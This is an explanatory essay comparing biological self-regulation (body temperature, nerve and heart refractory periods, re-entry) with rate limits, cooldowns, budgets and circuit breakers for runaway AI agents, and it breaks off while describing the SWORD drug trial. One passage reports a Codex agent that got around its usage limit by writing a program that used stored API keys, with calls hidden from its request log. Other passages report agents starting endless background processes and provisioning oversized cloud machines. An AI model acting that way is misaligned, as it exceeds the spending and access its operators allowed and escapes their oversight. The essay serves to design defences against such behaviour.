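# Homeostatic regulation in organisms and limits on how fast and how much AI agents act

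## What it means to regulate activity, in bodies and in AI agents

Homeostasis is the self-regulation that keeps a living organism's internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within a range it can survive. Much of this regulation works by limiting activity. A nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again immediately, and an animal that has eaten enough stops eating.

AI agents also need restraint. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or buying something, and other software carries them out. Agents do not tire, and some repeat a useless action until someone notices the charges. Developers therefore impose external limits, such as caps on spending and on calls per minute. Can the ways organisms restrain their own activity guide the design of those limits?

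The idea of borrowing the body's methods of regulation is older than AI agents. Walter Cannon, the American physiologist who coined the word homeostasis, thought these methods might be "suggestive for other kinds of organization" (quoted in the online encyclopedia Citizendium). In 1943 Cannon's collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth, with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, linked self-regulation in animals to the feedback devices that engineers were building (Billman 2020, *Homeostasis*). Wiener later named the joint field cybernetics. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that cybernetics is the theory AI agents lack.

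### The agent loop

In the agent loop, a model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its developer documentation. A user asks Claude to fix the failing tests for a code file called auth.ts. On its first turn, the model issues a command to run the tests, and the software runs it and returns three failures. On its second turn, the model calls tools to read the file and its tests. On its third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, which all pass. On its fourth, it writes a sentence reporting the fix and calls no tool, which ends the run.

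OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the software appends each tool's output to the text it sends the model and queries the model again, until the model stops calling tools. By default, then, the model's output determines when the loop ends. Anthropic's software offers optional caps on turns and spending. Without them, the loop runs until Claude finishes, which can take a long time for a request like "improve this codebase".

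When a step fails, the error message goes back to the model like any other result. Trying again is often sensible, since networks time out and models sometimes produce malformed text. But if the cause is permanent, the second attempt fails for the same reason and returns much the same message, and nothing in the loop makes a third attempt less likely than the second.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an unbounded retry loop in LiteRAG, an open-source project. Its planner requests a plan from a model, and a parser tries to convert the answer into a structure the program can use. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and requests another plan, repeating this until parsing succeeds. The loop has no retry cap, time limit or budget of tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill a model's text.

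Hou and colleagues scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 failures of this general kind. Unbounded retrying was the most common pattern, with 17 cases, and all 68 lacked a strong bound on the repeated path. They analysed the code without observing it run, so they identified loops that could continue indefinitely but did not measure how often this happens. According to *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), retries that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before an operator notices.

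Sometimes the model causes the problem even though the surrounding code works. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defined repetitive action as calling the same tool with the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns, and its evaluators saw this in 12.4% of one model's samples. One agent submitted "HEAD NORTH" three times. Wang and colleagues use "feedback blindness" to describe language models' tendency to regenerate an earlier plan without taking the tool's result into account.

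### Homeostasis in one case: body temperature

The French physiologist Claude Bernard proposed in 1854 that organisms hold their internal environment steady while conditions outside change. He also claimed that this steadiness makes a free and independent life possible. By Billman's account, physiologists largely ignored him for fifty years. Cannon introduced the term homeostasis in 1926 (Kuang and Naik, *How should we teach homeostasis?*, 2026). He built it on the Greek word for "similar" rather than the word for "same" because he meant a condition that varies within limits. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) traces how the vocabulary of control engineering entered physiology in the 1960s.

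The body regulates its temperature, for example, using sensors in the skin and brain. In the classic account, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, compares their readings with a set point of about 37 °C. A set point is the value or range that a regulator works to restore, and the error is the difference between the readings and the set point. If the body is too cold, the hypothalamus narrows blood vessels in the skin, so that less heat escapes, and triggers shivering. If the body is too hot, it widens the vessels and triggers sweating. These corrective responses weaken as the temperature returns to normal and the error shrinks.

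Wang and colleagues give the simplest mathematical form of such a regulator:

u(t) = K (r(t) − y(t))

Here r is the set point, y is the measured value and u is the corrective response at time t. The gain, K, sets how strongly the regulator responds to a given error, which is the difference between r and y. If the set point is 37 °C and body temperature is 36.5 °C, the error is half a degree, and doubling the gain makes the body shiver twice as hard.

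The real body departs from this formula because its responses have thresholds. According to *Human cold habituation*, physiologists describe a response to cold by the temperature at which it begins and by its slope against mean body temperature, which corresponds to the gain. *Recent updates on cold adaptation in population and laboratory studies* describes a zone between the temperatures at which extra heat production and sweating start, where the blood vessels of the skin do most of the regulating. The body can therefore let small errors pass without using energy to produce extra heat or losing water through sweat. Kuang and Naik complain that students come away believing body temperature is fixed at 37 °C, when it oscillates around a set point that can also shift.

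Delay also affects how well a regulator works. A radiator stays hot after the thermostat switches it off, so the room ends up warmer than the thermostat's setting. High gain combined with a long delay can make a regulator swing back and forth instead of settling. Software limits have delays too. Anthropic's dollar cap compares spending with the limit only after each model response arrives. The response that crosses the cap still completes, so the final bill can exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

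Not all physiologists accept the thermostat model of body temperature. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, Imeri (2017) describes teaching it to medical students until he learned of a rival account. In that account, each response has its own sensory input, pathway and threshold, and body temperature settles where the responses balance. No centre compares a reading with a set point. Responses that use little energy, such as narrowing the blood vessels, begin at small deviations, and those that use more, such as shivering, begin only if the first ones are not enough. If the rival account is right, anyone who wants to copy the body's design has a precedent for several independent limiters that respond to the same quantity, starting with those that use the fewest resources, but a poor precedent for one central governor.

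Imeri also distinguishes two ways of being too hot. In a fever, the set point rises (or, in the rival account, the thresholds do), and the patient shivers under a blanket although already warm. A marathon runner overheats with the set point unchanged, because sweating at full capacity cannot keep up with the heat. A temperature reading alone doesn't show which has happened. Similarly, an agent that does too much may be pursuing the wrong target, or its limiter may be too weak, and its level of activity alone doesn't show which.

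### Negative and positive feedback

Sweating in the heat is an example of negative feedback, in which a response opposes the deviation that caused it. In positive feedback, each action builds on the results of the last and leads to a larger action.

An agent loop always contains feedback in the loose sense that results return to the model. In the auth.ts example, the feedback is negative. The three failing tests are the error, zero is the set point, the edit is the corrective response, and activity ends when the error reaches zero. If a failure is permanent, the feedback is still negative, but the error in the formula never shrinks, so the response doesn't either. Similarly, a thermostat in a room with an open window runs the furnace all night while working as designed. LiteRAG's planner has the same fault, so even without positive feedback it can produce a runaway, meaning activity that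 continues or grows without progress because nothing in the loop reduces it.

In other cases, runaway activity does grow. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that language models can enter self-reinforcing loops that are hard to escape. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* also responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending. Hou and colleagues describe milder growth in an assistant published by NVIDIA. Whenever the model returns an empty answer, the code adds an instruction to give a real one and tries again. Each retry therefore sends more text and costs more than the last, even if the action rate (the number of external actions per unit of time) stays level.

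All these loops lack a second feedback path, through which the agent's activity so far would affect how much more it does. Cannon thought every steady state needed this kind of feedback. *Systems Biology*, a review of engineering methods in the study of cell signalling, quotes his principle that any tendency toward change meets increased action from whatever resists the change. If an agent were regulated this way, its tenth identical attempt would meet more resistance than its second. A fixed cap instead offers no resistance until the agent reaches the limit, then blocks every further action.

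### Four things a limiter can bound

"Limiting an agent" can mean four different things, and each has a counterpart in organisms.

| What the limiter bounds | In organisms | In AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The interval between actions | Refractory period: the time after a cell fires during which it cannot fire again, or needs a stronger stimulus | Cooldown: a minimum wait before the same kind of action |
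| The repetition of one action | Habituation: a decline in response to a repeated stimulus, which recovers when the stimulus stops | Loop detector: a check that recognises repeated actions without progress and reduces or stops them |
| The total | Finite energy | Action budget: a ceiling on the actions, tokens or money one task may use |
| The goal that drives the actions | Satiety: the drive fades once the need is met | A target that counts as enough, after which the agent stops |

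Real mechanisms do not always fit neatly into these categories. A rate limit, which caps actions per unit of time, bounds the average interval between actions but may allow a burst. A circuit breaker combines a running count with a wait, because it stops all calls once failures or spending pass a threshold and later tests whether to resume.

Each kind of limiter leaves gaps that only another kind can close. A one-minute cooldown still allows 1,440 useless purchases a day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop detector that fingerprints each tool call with its arguments and breaks the loop when a fingerprint recurs. An agent that changes one character on each attempt gets past that check, which is presumably why the guide also recommends checking whether the agent's state has changed. Budgets, by contrast, stop useful work along with waste. According to Anthropic's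 documentation, a cap of two turns would have stopped the auth.ts run before the edit, so the money would have been spent without fixing anything.

Some researchers have drawn the biological parallel for agents' budgets and goals. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats an agent's remaining tokens as its supply of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and proposes that the agent monitor this supply and switch to simpler reasoning as the tokens run low. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) applies the parallel to goals, using a motivational signal modelled on hunger and thirst that becomes more urgent as a deficit grows and fades once the agent has corrected it.

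Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, puts the restraint into the reward from which an agent learns:

reward = task reward − λ × homeostatic cost

The penalty rises as internal variables, such as energy or accumulated load, leave their preferred ranges, and λ sets how heavily it weighs against task success. If λ is large enough, finishing more work no longer makes up for overload. Candia-Rivera presents the scheme as an abstraction from physiology, not a copy of it, which seems like the right aim.

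### What "tested" could mean

The attraction of biological designs is that they come already tested. That word covers three quite different kinds of evidence.

Natural selection shaped the mechanisms that regulate organisms' bodies. These mechanisms worked well enough for an organism's ancestors to reproduce in their surroundings, but they can fail when the surroundings change. In *Homeostasis, Inflammation, and Disease Susceptibility*, Kotas and Medzhitov (2015) suggest viewing obesity, hypertension and type 2 diabetes, which have all become more common with modern life, as failures of homeostasis. An AI agent's circumstances are even further from those of our ancestors than modern life is, so a mechanism that works in the body may not work in an agent.

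Kakitsuba and Mekjavic (2017), in *Diurnal variation in the core interthreshold zone*, measured the gap between the onset of shivering and the onset of sweating in ten men, in the morning, afternoon and evening of a single day. Laboratory experiments like this can establish that a mechanism exists and measure it. But these measurements are of human bodies, and applying them to software requires an argument from analogy.

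For an engineer, the most useful evidence comes from attaching the limiter to working agents and measuring what happens. *Gubernaut* (2026) attempts this, starting from biology. It is a controller for language-model agents, with an internal "arousal" level that rises with hostile messages and falls by a fixed amount at each step. The controller then gives the model an instruction and limits how random its next output may be. Its developers describe it as validated across independent model families, but they withhold the gain and the decay rate, so outsiders can check the form of the control law but cannot rebuild the controller. It also mainly regulates how an agent reacts to provocation, rather than how often it acts.

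Khan's trials of spending caps are not based on biology and are easier to interpret. In 160 live tests on two commercial models, no run exceeded its cap. Khan also compared his mechanism, which uses the Rust programming language to reject code that would spend the same budget twice, with a four-line counter. With a single agent, neither overshot in 30 runs. When several agents shared a budget in parallel, a carelessly written counter overshot in all 30 runs, but Khan's mechanism and a carefully written counter never did. A limiter modelled on habituation or the refractory period needs to be compared in the same way with the simplest cap that might work.

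## How deployed agents run away, and the limits now placed on them

Operators usually learn of a runaway from the bill, and some then complain to the software's developers. Khan collected these complaints into a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and April 2026. In each case a user reported that an agent had used more than it should have, whereas Hou and colleagues looked for loops that could run away.

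### What the catalogue contains

Khan started with agent projects on GitHub, where developers publish code and track faults. Each project needed at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, and either a budget setting or a fault report with runaway spending in its title. Khan searched the projects' fault reports for words like "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each of the 110 put a figure on the loss, described a specific mechanism, or included an acknowledgement of the problem from the project's maintainers.

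The 63 confirmed overruns are a subset of these 110 rows. Of the rest, 28 record a maintainer's admission that a budget control is missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline. Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Rows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Cost observability: the software hides or miscounts spending | 22 | 9 |
| Context amplification: the text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
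| Storage amplification: stored data keeps growing | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control available | 12 | 6 |
| Fan-out: one agent starts many others, which draw on the same budget | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops form the largest group, as they did in Hou and colleagues' scan, although the 27 rows include requests and admissions as well as overruns. A second reader coded the rows again without seeing the original labels. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two raters reached 0.84, which is very good, on the kind of report (a fixed fault, an unfixed one, a maintainer's statement or a feature request), but only 0.44 on the mechanism. Khan therefore calls the eight groups exploratory, and I would not rely on the exact figure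 of 27.

The count for cost observability is firmer, at 0.78.

That group is also hard to design a limiter for, because negative feedback depends on a measurement that is missing or wrong here. In *Codex Credits Dissappearing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone who appears to be on the company's support staff concedes that users cannot see which job used up their budget. Support staff could not easily see it either. In one account, a single job had consumed most of the weekly limit.

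Monitoring an agent can itself use many tokens. The largest single call in Khan's catalogue, which used up to 2 million tokens, came from a component meant to observe the agent's history.

The catalogue has overruns from projects that separate teams built, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having had them. As a check, Khan took 20 highly starred projects under the search term "LLM agent", whether or not anyone had complained about costs, and read 186 of their 3,461 reports. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one report that qualified. The choice of keywords therefore probably did not create the pattern, though only one person coded this sample, often from a title and a first comment. The sample also doesn't measure the share of runs that end in an overrun, which could still be tiny.

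The yearly counts rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but agent software also spread quickly over those years, and Khan does not infer a trend from the counts. Maintainers often fixed a fault within a day or two of hearing about it. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but a collection of complaints would miss such cases because users don't complain about overruns that never happen.

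### Runaways outside the catalogue

The largest loss that Khan records is about $2,150. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour, with no attacker involved. A financial-services company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls. Because the agent could also write to the billing databases, the loop disrupted live transactions.

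Churchill runs a small AI firm and had no part in the case. The post cites a Google Cloud and Mandiant report through the news site Help Net Security. This is presumably *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. It describes companies letting agents call outside services and adjust production systems. Churchill does not name the company, and the figures have been retold twice, so they are best treated as approximate.

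*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of the DN42 scan. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the routing techniques used on the internet. On 9 May 2026 an agent asked the administrators to register it so that it could index the network for its user, and said that the user's key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire the following week. Some participants amused themselves by gaslighting the agent and wasting its outgoing AWS traffic. The operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

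Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that the agent had provisioned oversized infrastructure. This was a bigger problem than retrying, because rented machines cost money whether or not the agent does anything else. The bill came to about $270 an hour. Limiting the agent's action rate would have done little, since a few commands can start a large, continuing charge. The goal also had no natural stopping point, at least if the agent took it literally. DN42's private address range, fd00::/8, contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, and a scanner checking a billion per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years to cover them.

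*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes how a Codex agent got around a working usage limit in July 2026. The agent had a "keep going until done" type of goal and access to a file of API keys. When the subscription's allowance ran out, it wrote a program that used those keys to call the models at metered prices. On 19 July the program made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. The requests didn't appear in Codex's request log because separate Python processes had made them. The program could also switch between OpenAI and Google's Gemini, and both companies charged for its use.

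This account comes from one user, though the user cites a billing export. If it is accurate, it points to a serious difference from biology, because a nerve cell in its refractory period has no second membrane to fire through, while an agent that can write programs and read keys may well find another route to the same model.

Sometimes the fault seems to lie in the software around the model. *GPT-5.6* reports that a single Codex session on 29 July made 25,000 calls, produced no results and used up the user's whole usage allowance. Larger jobs earlier that month had finished without trouble. The user guesses from log files that the cause was a loop of restarts and compaction, the step in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more. Both of Khan's entries for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also describe compaction loops, and in one of them the user spent $235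 in four days.

### Rate limits and the token bucket

The standard way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket, and Anthropic's documentation describes its API limits in these terms. The bucket's tokens are permits to act, not the tokens of text that a model reads and writes.

Suppose a bucket gains one permit per second, up to a maximum of 20, so an agent cannot save up more than that however long it sits idle. Each action uses one permit. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses the action or makes it wait.

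Now suppose that an idle agent attempts 50 calls at once. Twenty go through immediately, and the other 30 follow at one per second over the next half minute. If the agent then pauses for ten seconds, it has ten permits for its next burst. With capacity C and refill rate r, the number of actions N in any period of length T obeys

N ≤ C + rT

so in an hour this agent can take at most 20 + 3,600 = 3,620 actions. The allowance for bursts is useful because real work is uneven. An agent may need to open a dozen files in a second and then spend a minute on one answer, and a cooldown after every call would slow it for no benefit.

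Based on the reported figures, this bucket would have cut the accounting agent's calls from 15,000 to 3,620 and its bill from $50,000 to about $12,000, which is still far too much to spend because of one corrupted field.

Whether a tighter limit would do better depends on what else it would stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, Peter Steinberger, who developed the agent software OpenClaw, ran about 100 Codex instances on purpose. They made 7.6 million requests in 30 days, and OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, covers the cost. The fleet averaged more than 10,000 requests an hour, day and night, so a limit on the whole account's rate could hardly stop the accounting agent without also stopping a fleet like this one.

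A limit on each agent separately could stop the accounting agent without slowing Steinberger's instances. His instances averaged about 105 requests an hour each, and the accounting agent reportedly made over 140 times as many. But the program that spent $453 in a day averaged only 80 requests an hour, so any rate limit low enough to stop it would also have throttled Steinberger's agents, which were doing work their owner wanted.

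Counting calls also doesn't measure how many tokens each one uses. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines Codex's goal mode, in which the software restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn until the model meets the goal. Even when the agent is only waiting for something, each check resends the whole conversation to the model, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the company's archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. Some of those tokens surely went to useful work, since people presumably choose goal mode for their longest jobs.

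A rate limit can also worsen the loop it is meant to slow. Software commonly refuses requests over the limit by returning an error, and an agent that retries after errors will retry after this one. Khan's second sample includes a case labeled "rate-limit amplification." If the refusal states how long to wait, the software around the agent can avoid this problem by waiting that long before it retries.

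### Circuit breakers

Unlike a token bucket, a circuit breaker takes account of whether calls succeed. It sits between a program and a service the program calls, and is always in one of three states. The names of the states come from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit but not an open one.

- **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. If failures reach a threshold, say five in a minute, the breaker opens.
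- **Open.** The breaker refuses every call at once, without contacting the service. After a set time, say 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open.** The breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and resets its count. If the call fails, the breaker opens again and the 30 seconds start over.

With these settings, an agent that hits a permanent fault makes five quick attempts and then one every 30 seconds, or about 125 in the first hour. The token bucket would have allowed 3,620. If the fault clears, the agent can resume within 30 seconds without anyone's help.

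Whether a breaker stops a loop depends on what it counts as a failure. In the accounting case, the formatting tool failed, but the calls to the model presumably succeeded, each returning another plausible plan. A breaker that monitored only the model's API would therefore have stayed closed and let the calls continue. LiteRAG's planner has the same problem, because its failures occur in the parser. To stop either loop, a breaker would have to count failed repairs or failed parses, and then block calls to the model as well as to the broken tool.

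On DN42, perhaps nothing failed. The machines ran and AWS charged for them. A breaker for this case would have to trip on spending, which makes the half-open state harder to design. A service that was down may recover in 30 seconds, but waiting does not restore the money spent, so a trial call cannot show whether the agent should continue. Somebody has to approve more spending, or the breaker has to wait for a new budget period.

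Churchill wants agents to stop and call a human whenever they meet an error they cannot resolve. That was clearly right for the accounting agent. As a general rule, it would often call people in needlessly, because many errors go away on the second try. A circuit breaker's threshold allows for these errors by permitting some failures before it stops further attempts.

### What providers stop, and what they only report

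OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models. The entry is mainly about outsiders who overload an application or run up its owner's bill, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". Wiggers reports one such case, in which attackers extracted access keys from a three-person agency and used them to run Claude models through AWS, leaving the agency with a $14,000 bill for one day. OWASP's remedies include rate limits, quotas, timeouts and monitoring, which apply just as well when an operator's own agent causes the damage.

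Providers supply some of these controls, but many are optional, and some do not stop anything.

| Limit | On by default? | What happens when an agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs | Yes | The provider refuses calls until capacity returns |
| Usage limit on a Codex subscription | Yes | Codex stops until the allowance renews or the user pays for more |
| OpenAI's cap on the length of one answer | No | The answer ends, but the agent can request another |
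| OpenAI's spend limit for an organisation | No | Spending may continue: one user's bill passed the limit by $212 |
| Anthropic's caps on an agent's turns and spending | No | The run ends, sometimes a little over the spending cap |
| AWS budget alert | No | AWS sends a message, and everything keeps running |
| AWS budget action | No | AWS withdraws permissions or stops machines, once its billing data show the breach |

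The $212 comes from the user whose agent wrote its own program. That user had set a $600 limit for the organisation and received a July bill of $812.47. The limit may have only triggered a warning or taken effect too late. Either way, a user who enters a number in a field labelled "limit" will reasonably expect spending to stop there.

Prepayment should be safer if automatic recharging is off, because an empty balance then stops the agent. The same user had it on, and the card recharged the balance three times. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a similar case. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor and a regular Codex user, came home from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. Each charge was too small to attract attention.

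AWS has a different weakness. Wiggers reports that practitioners warn that cloud billing lags roughly a day behind what an agent spends. The DN42 agent ran for only 24 hours, so its operator could have received the first alert after the damage was done. Khan rates AWS's budget actions above any limit that runs on the customer's own machines, because the customer's code cannot bypass them. That seems right when an agent overspends slowly, but an action that waits for billing data is little better than an alert when an agent spends $50,000 in an hour.

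Developers can also put limits in the agent's instructions, but these are weaker still because they work only as long as the model follows them. A configuration that a Codex user posted in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* includes an instruction that sub-agents not start further sub-agents unless the user asks. It also limits the number of sub-agents open at once to two, and the software enforces that limit.

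Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, often cap the number of turns or steps. Developers sometimes treat these caps as spending limits, but they don't limit spending. Khan ran one retry loop under five existing limiters, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a budget of two cents. All five allowed overspending in every one of 30 runs. Three of them counted turns or steps. In a related test with a budget of about half a cent, counters of this kind let spending reach nearly 14 times the budget. The other two tracked money but checked it only after each call returned, so they let one call too many through. Khan's own mechanism reserves the estimated cost before each call, and it never allowed overspending. In one test with the half-cent budget, it stayed within budget by not letting the run start.

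These budgets were so small that a single call could exceed them, and 14 times half a cent is still under eight cents. With a budget of $50 and calls that cost a few cents each, checking the budget after each call would lead to almost no overspending. The timing of the check matters more when single calls are expensive, and the accounting agent's calls reportedly averaged more than three dollars.

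## Refractory periods and cooldowns

A cooldown makes an agent wait before its next call, whereas a spending check that runs after each call does not. Nerve and heart cells have a similar pause, called the refractory period, which comes from the same mechanism that produces their signals.

### How a nerve cell enforces a pause

A nerve cell signals by firing a spike, a brief reversal of the voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 60 millivolts more negative than the outside. The membrane contains sodium channels, which are pores with two gates. At rest, the activation gate is shut and the inactivation gate is open.

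StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, and Stony Brook University's *Changes in Sodium and Potassium Conductances* describe what happens next:

1. An input makes the inside of the cell less negative. At a threshold voltage the activation gates open, sodium ions rush in and the voltage climbs to about +40 millivolts. Potassium channels begin to open too, but more slowly.
2. The inactivation gates close and stop the flow of sodium. The potassium channels are now fully open, so potassium ions leave and the voltage falls. This is the absolute refractory period.
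3. The voltage dips a little below its resting level. Some sodium channels have recovered, but some potassium channels are still open. This is the relative refractory period.

In the absolute phase, no input, however strong, can make the cell fire. In the relative phase a strong enough input can, and according to PhysiologyWeb the strength needed starts very high and gradually falls to its normal level. The whole pause generally lasts about a millisecond in a nerve cell, although researchers have measured some pauses longer than 20 milliseconds.

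A neuron needs no separate timer to enforce its refractory period, because each spike inactivates the channels that the next spike needs, whether or not the first one had a useful effect. But producing one tool call doesn't make a language model less able to produce another, so an agent's timer has to be in the software around the model.

### What a pause does to the rate

Suppose that inputs strong enough to fire a rested cell arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and that the cell ignores any that arrive within a time τ after a spike. After each spike the cell is dead for τ and then waits, on average, 1/λ for the next input. The average interval between spikes is therefore τ + 1/λ, and the firing rate r is one divided by that:

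r = λ / (1 + λτ)

*Low-dimensional firing-rate dynamics for populations of renewal-type spiking neurons* (2020) gives the firing rate of a model neuron with an absolute refractory period as λ/(1 + λτ), where λ is the number of inputs per second and τ is the length of the period in seconds. If 500 inputs arrive per second and the period is 2 milliseconds, λτ is 1 and the neuron fires 250 times per second. It can never fire more than 1/τ, or 500, times per second, however many inputs arrive.

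The pause also makes the spikes more regular. A common measure of irregularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their average, which is 1 for random spikes. In this model it equals 1/(1 + λτ), so for the cell above it is one half. Real cells seem to behave much like the model. *A simple model for low variability in neural spike trains* (2018) fitted a single refractory period to each of two types of recorded cell, and the fitted model predicted how the variance of the spike count changes with its mean, even at high firing rates.

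The same arithmetic applies to an agent. Suppose its requests to use a tool arrive at random, 40 per minute on average, and the tool has a 3-second cooldown. Three seconds is 0.05 minutes, so λτ is 2 and about 13 requests per minute go through, below the maximum of 20 per minute that the cooldown allows.

Under the same cooldown, the accounting agent that reportedly made 15,000 calls in under an hour could have made at most 1,200, which would have cost about $4,000 instead of $50,000 at its average cost per call. The cooldown reduces a runaway agent's rapid calls by a much larger fraction than it reduces ordinary work, but it still blocks two thirds of the requests from an agent making 40 a minute, and it never stops the runaway agent completely.

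The formula assumes that requests made during the pause are lost, as inputs to a refractory cell are. Software often queues them instead. If 40 requests arrive per minute and 20 go through, the queue grows by 20 per minute, and the agent acts at its maximum rate until the backlog clears. Dropping requests avoids the backlog but is safe only if the dropped requests were redundant.

### Why the heart needs a longer pause

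In heart muscle, the absolute refractory phase lasts about 200 milliseconds and the relative phase about 50, according to the textbook chapter *Cardiac muscle cells*. In skeletal muscle, the absolute phase lasts only 1 to 3 milliseconds. A skeletal muscle cell can therefore fire again long before its twitch is over, and a rapid series of spikes merges the twitches into a steady contraction called tetany. Tetany is useful for tasks like carrying a suitcase, but it would be fatal in the heart, which has to relax between beats to fill with blood.

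The heart's refractory period lasts about as long as a contraction takes to have its effect. It seems sensible to set agents' cooldowns the same way. If a server needs 90 seconds to restart, an agent allowed to restart it every 30 seconds can keep it down indefinitely, and a two-minute cooldown would prevent that. A single default for all tools would be too long for reading a file or too short for restarting a server.

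The long pause also normally keeps a beat from circulating. Each beat is a wave of spikes that spreads from cell to cell, and it usually dies out because all the tissue around it has just fired. In re-entry, the wave travels around a loop of tissue and returns to its starting point after the cells there have recovered, so it fires them again and keeps going round.

The American biologist Alfred Mayer produced a circulating wave in rings cut from jellyfish, whose pulsations he described as "so regular and sustained as to recall the movement of clockwork". The physiologist George Mines then did the same with a ring of tortoise heart. As *Electrophysiological Mechanisms of Gastrointestinal Arrhythmogenesis* recounts, Mines saw that a fast wave with a long period of excitation occupied the whole ring at once and died out, while a slow wave with a short refractory period could keep circling because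 the tissue ahead of it had recovered. He suggested this could explain some attacks of racing heartbeat in patients.

Cardiologists express the condition as a wavelength:

wavelength = conduction speed × refractory period

Re-entry can persist if the wavelength is shorter than the available circuit. *Determinants of myocardial conduction velocity* credits this condition partly to Mines and partly to Wiener and Rosenblueth, who also connected self-regulation in animals with engineers' feedback devices. Re-entry also needs a place where the wave can pass in only one direction. Otherwise the wave travels around the loop both ways, and the two halves meet and extinguish each other.

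For example, suppose a wave travels at 50 centimetres per second around a circuit 10 centimetres long, and the tissue has a refractory period of 250 milliseconds. The wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, which is longer than the circuit. The wave returns to its starting point after 200 milliseconds, 50 milliseconds too early, and dies out. If damage slows conduction to 20 centimetres per second, the wavelength shrinks to 5 centimetres. The wave now takes 500 milliseconds to return, and by then the tissue has recovered, so it can keep circulating. This is one reason a heart attack leaves people prone to dangerous rhythms. *From evidence-based medicine to digital twin technology for predicting ventricular tachycardia* describes how scarred tissue conducts more slowly and along zigzag paths. In a healthy heart, the wavelength is long enough that normally only one wave can occur per beat, according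 to the review *Cardiac arrhythmogenesis*.

Agents that trigger one another can form a loop too. Suppose one agent's bug report prompts a second agent to change some code, the change fails a test, and the failure prompts the first agent to file another report. If the round trip takes ten minutes, each agent acts only six times an hour, which looks harmless. A 3-second cooldown on each agent would never delay anything, because a cooldown has an effect only if it is longer than the round trip. Slow loops are therefore harder to stop than fast ones, as in the heart.

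Even a 15-minute cooldown might not end this loop. If the software held the early report and released it when the cooldown ended, the loop would only slow from six rounds an hour to four. Heart tissue doesn't store an impulse that arrives too early, and the software would likewise have to discard the early report to end the loop.

The condition also applies to a single agent. If each model call in LiteRAG's retry loop takes 10 seconds, a 3-second cooldown timed from the start of the previous call expires before that call finishes, so it never delays the next one.

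### The SWORD trial

If re-entry depends on a short wavelength, a drug that lengthens the refractory period should prevent it. Drugs that do this are called class III antiarrhythmics, and the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* explains their action this way. Many of them block potassium channels, which delays the fall in voltage after a spike.

By the 1990s there was good reason to try giving heart attack survivors a drug that prolongs the heart cells' electrical spike. Sudden death accounted for up to half of the deaths among survivors with weakened hearts, and early trials of amiodarone, one such drug, had looked promising. *Survival with oral d-sotalol in patients with left ventricular dysfunction* (1995) described the plan for SWORD, a large trial of d-sotalol, which blocks potassium channels more selectively than amiodarone does.

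*Effect of d-sotalol on mortality in patients with left ventricular dysfunction* (Waldo, Camm and colleagues, 1996) reports a trial in patients whose main pumping chamber ejected 40% or less of its blood with each beat. The patients had either had a heart attack in the previous 6 to 42 days, or had an older one and symptoms of heart failure. The investigators randomly assigned them to d-sotalol or a placebo twice a day. They had planned to enroll 6,400 patients but stopped the trial after 3,121 because too many were dying on the drug.

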